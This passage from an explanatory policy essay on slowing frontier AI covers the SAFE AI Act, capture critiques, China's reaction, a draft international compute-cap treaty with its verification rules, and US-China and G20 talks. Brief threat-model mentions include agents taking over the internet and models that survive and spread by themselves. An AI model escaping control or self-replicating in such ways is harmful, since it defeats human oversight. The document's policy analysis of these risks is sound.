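| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended harm to third parties, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei wants. But most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. Amodei forecast in September that agents might be able to take over the internet by September 2027. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would come too late for a model that a company uses only for its own research.

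### Who benefits and who enforces

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to serve themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf had made a similar charge about the September essay from a very different political position. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere. But he thinks that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, since the government would require rivals to copy Anthropic's existing practices, and that Anthropic would revise them if they got in its way. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public. Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI would postpone its stock market listing until it could make confident safety decisions.

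The charge has some merit, though a proposal that serves a company's interests can still be good policy. If every company waits 60 days, the leader keeps its lead, much as the Baruch Plan would have preserved the American lead in nuclear weapons. Rules can also favor rich companies over poor ones. But Anthropic's delay to its own training gives its rivals a chance to catch up, and the power to block a training run could hurt the leading developer most.

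Karpf's objection to embedded evaluators is more serious. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn far less than the company's own staff, many will apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to watch, and if the industry pays them well, they will depend on it. He thinks the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

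Amodei's November proposal answers part of this, because companies would have to admit evaluators by law and could not simply send them away. It does not settle who would pay the evaluators or where the government would find enough qualified people. Karpf would also rely more on existing regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, to hold companies liable for harm.

### China's response

The September essay also called for continued restrictions on sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. It warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, but accepted that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. In response, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking "technological hegemony" in AI, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The ministry treated a chief executive's essay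 as evidence of American policy, although the president had just refused to slow down.

The foreign ministry was milder. Its spokesperson said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper AI governance, and called on all parties to promote open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The best-known phrase, "Cold War playbook", came from an editorial in the state-run Global Times, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

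Chinese researchers quoted by the same newspaper raised a harder problem, the conflict between cooperation and rivalry. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said that Amodei wanted to cooperate with China and contain it at the same time. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a research organisation based in New York, raised the same problem without hostility in comments to ABC News. If the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to chips, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

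The United States could offer China looser chip controls as part of a deal, but Amodei wants to keep the controls. The two governments can still cooperate on smaller measures. After a Chinese state visit in late September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

### Whether slowing at home is enough

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly supported Amodei's September call. AFP's *Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) lists competition and the US government's reluctance among the obstacles. Such support is easy to give until a company has to delay something. It would matter more if the companies were in a stag hunt, where each is willing to slow down once it trusts the others to do so. Trust between countries is much weaker. In TechRadar's *Pacing The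 Frontier*, the security consultant John Strand doubts that restrictions by individual companies or countries can last until the United States, China and the main developers negotiate together.

Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that a pause would delay great benefits, and that developers can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. The argument about authoritarian states is strongest against a pause by the United States alone, and weaker against one that China joins. The argument about safety depends on how long it would take to learn to make very capable models safe.

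The AI Futures Project disagrees with him most on that question. Lifland supports most of his proposed rules and the waiting period, though he wants a longer one. But he thinks many years of slower development are needed to make the risk very small, and the United States is less than a year ahead of China. A US slowdown could use up that lead long before researchers had solved the problem. He also doubts that regulators can reliably judge whether a model's safeguards match its capabilities, so he would rather limit how much compute companies may use for AI research.

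Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. A pause would be more convincing than a speech because the United States would be sacrificing progress. It would also be risky, since a failed negotiation that lasted six months could use up most of the American lead.

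## A proposed international limit on AI training

A slowdown by the United States alone could last only until China caught up, so a longer one would need an agreement that let each country verify the other's compliance. A draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to propose a moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues went further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), specifying definitions, numerical limits and inspection rules. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Their agreement would therefore last until AI development could safely continue, which could take decades. They accept that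 no government is ready to sign it.

### How the agreement would work

The agreement limits the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers must report the training run in advance and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
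| More than 10²³ for further training of a model that already exists | Banned |

The ceiling of 10²⁴ calculations is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Companies could keep running those models but not improve them much. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better methods will make later models more capable for the same number of calculations. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what countries already had and required them to scrap dozens of warships.

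Governments would enforce the ceiling by gathering AI chips in monitored data centres. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and move these clusters, and would then update a register of them every 90 days. They would also have to give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

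The limit on clusters supports the limit on training. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² calculations, so they would take nearly two years to reach 10²⁴. Hobbyists are unlikely to break the rules by accident, and someone cheating with one small cluster would progress very slowly.

Inspectors would track new chips from the few factories that make them. They would also have to find the chips already sold, because a secret project needs only enough unmonitored chips for its own training, even if that is a tiny share of the world's total. Smuggling into China shows how hard it is to track chips after sale, although a Chinese government that had joined the agreement would help look for them.

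A limit on computing power would not be effective for long if researchers kept finding ways to train more capable AI with less of it. The agreement therefore also bans research that would advance general-purpose AI or defeat the monitoring. It allows exceptions for uses such as safety tests, medical technology and self-driving cars.

The United States and China would initially run the agreement through a council in which each had a veto. A technical body would carry out inspections. Its director could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Each country could also use its own intelligence agencies to check on the other. Members would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions at first, and could go as far as disrupting a project that threatened to produce superintelligence.

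### Why it limits training and not use

Inspectors can find the large data centres used for training, but a finished model runs on so few chips that inspectors would have to monitor small clusters all over the world to stop people from using a dangerous one.

Deleting the model would not reassure rivals, because inspectors can watch a country cut up a missile but cannot confirm that nobody has another copy of a file. Barnett, who also helped write the proposed agreement, explains that ordinary training puts copies of a model on many chips and saves many intermediate versions. A developer could secretly keep a copy much more easily than an outsider could steal one.

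The proposal would strictly limit AI development but leave the use of existing models almost unrestricted. Hospitals and companies could keep using the AI they rely on, which would make the agreement cheaper and more popular than shutting down all AI.

A limit on training alone works only if existing models are safe enough to run freely. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought they were, but that assumption is weaker now. Barnett would restrain any model that could substantially help to build a catastrophically dangerous successor, even if the model itself were harmless. According to Amodei, AI models were already helping to build their successors in 2026. If governments decided that an existing model was too dangerous, they would also need to monitor its use, which would make the agreement far more intrusive.

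### Checking for banned research

Vaynman and Volpe expected military AI to fall in their "dead zone", where inspectors cannot check compliance without exposing too many secrets. The proposed limit focuses on chips to try to avoid this problem, since chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, but research leaves them much less to inspect.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check for banned research or discourage it, including protecting whistleblowers, interviewing researchers and placing auditors inside AI companies. Some are not ready to use. Enforcement is easier because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, and because many ideas need large experiments to show whether they work. Scher expects criminal penalties to deter most people, and guesses that research effort would fall to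 between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

Small experiments and secret state programmes would be the hardest to detect. Interviews with researchers will also reveal less as AI systems do more of the research.

Carlsmith estimates how quickly a hidden project could catch up with a paused leader, using research which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with 10% of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. A ban would probably slow these efficiency gains, but AI systems that do research could speed them up. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding back the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts that a pause could last for decades. The Biological Weapons Convention's failure to stop the Soviet Union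 from running Biopreparat supports that doubt.

### How governments could lose the option

Governments that don't want a limit today might want one later. Barnett describes 15 developments that could make restraint much harder or impossible by then, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one:

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
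| Hardware | | Governments lose track of existing chips; governments cannot track new chips | Cheats defeat the monitoring of chips |
| Training limits | Methods keep getting more efficient; new approaches need far less training | Developers train one model across many small clusters; research limits fail | |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can survive and spread by itself | | |
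| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; AI spreads to more countries or the great powers fall out | AI companies gain too much influence; countries refuse inspections; nobody punishes violations |

The five developments in the first column all involve knowledge or models, which people can copy, as they copied encryption software. Governments can reverse their position on inspections but not the spread of a more efficient method.

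The developments can also make one another worse. If governments lose track of many chips, for example, each improvement in efficiency becomes more dangerous because it can be used on more unmonitored chips.

Barnett warns that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to recognise a model capable enough to be dangerous in this way. He therefore recommends acting early. Governments could track AI chips, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor chips, and require companies to report their models' capabilities. These steps would be much less burdensome than a halt. They would also help a government that only wanted to slow AI down or make companies use certain safety techniques, so even governments that doubt they will ever want a ban have reason to take them.

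### Objections to a long halt

Scher and colleagues respond to the common view that adapting to AI would have fewer downsides than halting it. They argue that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be cheap to carry out and too hard to defend against. Even where defenders can eventually win, attackers may have better tools for a while. The slow repair of flaws found through Project Glasswing makes this second point more convincing, but that point supports delaying the release of particular abilities at least as well as it supports halting AI progress for decades.

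Another objection is that the agreement would concentrate power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because private companies may build superintelligence with little public oversight and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it.

Carlsmith takes the danger more seriously. Within a country, a regulator can approve a technology without owning it. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft but doesn't build them. Countries have no neutral regulator above them, so attempts at restraint may push governments towards a single joint project or letting one dominant country impose the rules. The draft agreement avoids a single project, but it lets two governments decide what everyone else may train. Other countries might resent this, much as many resent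 the privileges of the five recognised nuclear powers.

Restraint could also help authoritarian countries. Carlsmith criticises some AI safety advocates for being unwilling to admit this. An agreement might give countries that are behind time to catch up, though in theory it could freeze every country in place. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. That lead might not disappear at once, since American companies could keep running better models than China would be allowed to train. China could then complain, as the Soviet Union did about the Baruch Plan, that the agreement preserved its rival's advantage.

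A halt can also delay progress that then arrives all at once when the halt ends. Suppose chipmakers increase the supply of AI chips tenfold during a halt, and researchers make training three times as efficient despite the restrictions. The first developer to resume could train a model with the equivalent of 30 times as much compute as before. Society would have had no chance to get used to the models in between. Governments could reduce this danger by raising the limit in stages. Carlsmith prefers this approach, with developers required to meet a safety standard before each increase.

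Requiring approval for each step is difficult when rivals give the approval. A company can show its methods to a regulator in its own country and expect them to stay secret, but it has to assume that inspectors from a rival country will leak them, and any secret project would benefit from them. The draft agreement faces this problem from the start, because inspectors would see all the code and data for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations. They could not take data out of the building, but they could remember the methods they saw.

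The rules must also leave room for the safety research that the halt is supposed to allow. Scher and colleagues don't expect AI systems to do this research quickly or safely enough to justify a short pause. Carlsmith thinks AI systems could do much of it within a few years if the rules gave researchers access to capable models and enough compute to run them. If so, an agreement that halted all AI work would waste much of the time it gained.

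Finally, delay has drawbacks even if everyone complies. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk that a catastrophe unrelated to AI ruins humanity's future at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than a threshold of between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. The lower figure applies to people who care mainly about humanity's long-term future.

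If five years of research cut the risk from 20% to 10%, each year would reduce it by an average of two percentage points, easily enough to justify the delay. If ten more years cut it only from 1% to 0.5%, each year would reduce it by an average of 0.05 points, too little to justify the delay even by the lower figure. This is a good argument against waiting for near-certainty, but a weak one against a first pause of a few years.

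### Steering AI instead of stopping it

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that an AI race is dangerous because the United States could lose, the race could start a war, or humans could lose control of the winning AI. They see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and fear that American talk of a race could provoke it to start.

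Even so, Rendall and colleagues suggest that channelling AI's development may be more feasible than restricting its capabilities, partly because more efficient methods will probably let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware in the long run. Restrictions would also be hard to enforce. They find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over AI research that looked harmless, although a government might take that risk if it thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. The draft agreement's last resort, disrupting a violator's project, would therefore be most credible against weaker countries.

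Channelling would mean favouring kinds of AI that help defenders more than attackers, which resembles Sandberg's differential technology development. It would also mean sharing ways to keep AI under control, since no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

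Unlike a training limit, this is something one country can start without waiting for the others. But Rendall and colleagues accept that it is not yet clear whether or how anyone can tilt superintelligence towards defence. Shared safety methods also help only if developers take the time to use them, which they may not do in a race. Steering and limits would therefore work better together.

### US-China and G20 talks in December 2026

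Diplomacy has so far produced plans for communication. Besides the hotline for AI incidents, the United States and China agreed in late September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). They also set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from both governments, except that the White House used Trump's term "super intelligence" where China wrote "AI". The presidents' views differed more. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi Jinping stressed that it must develop under human control.

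The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning.

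A hotline could help the two governments contain an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not limit training or require either government to give up a model, count its chips or admit inspectors. It could still be a first step towards a limit. Scher and colleagues also propose a gradual version of their agreement that begins with openness and confidence-building, and Barnett suggests that the two countries tell each other where their largest AI data centres are. That exchange would be more useful for a training limit than a hotline, because it would give inspectors a list of sites to check.

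On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a broader international agreement that humans must always remain in control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks are closest to what a training limit would need, because evaluators who already had access to AI companies could later check how much compute those companies used. But the compact is still a proposal, and its four subjects do not include a cap on training.

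The G20 usually works by consensus, so the United States or China could block any limit. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is not a member, so tracking new chips would require a separate arrangement, perhaps like the one under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
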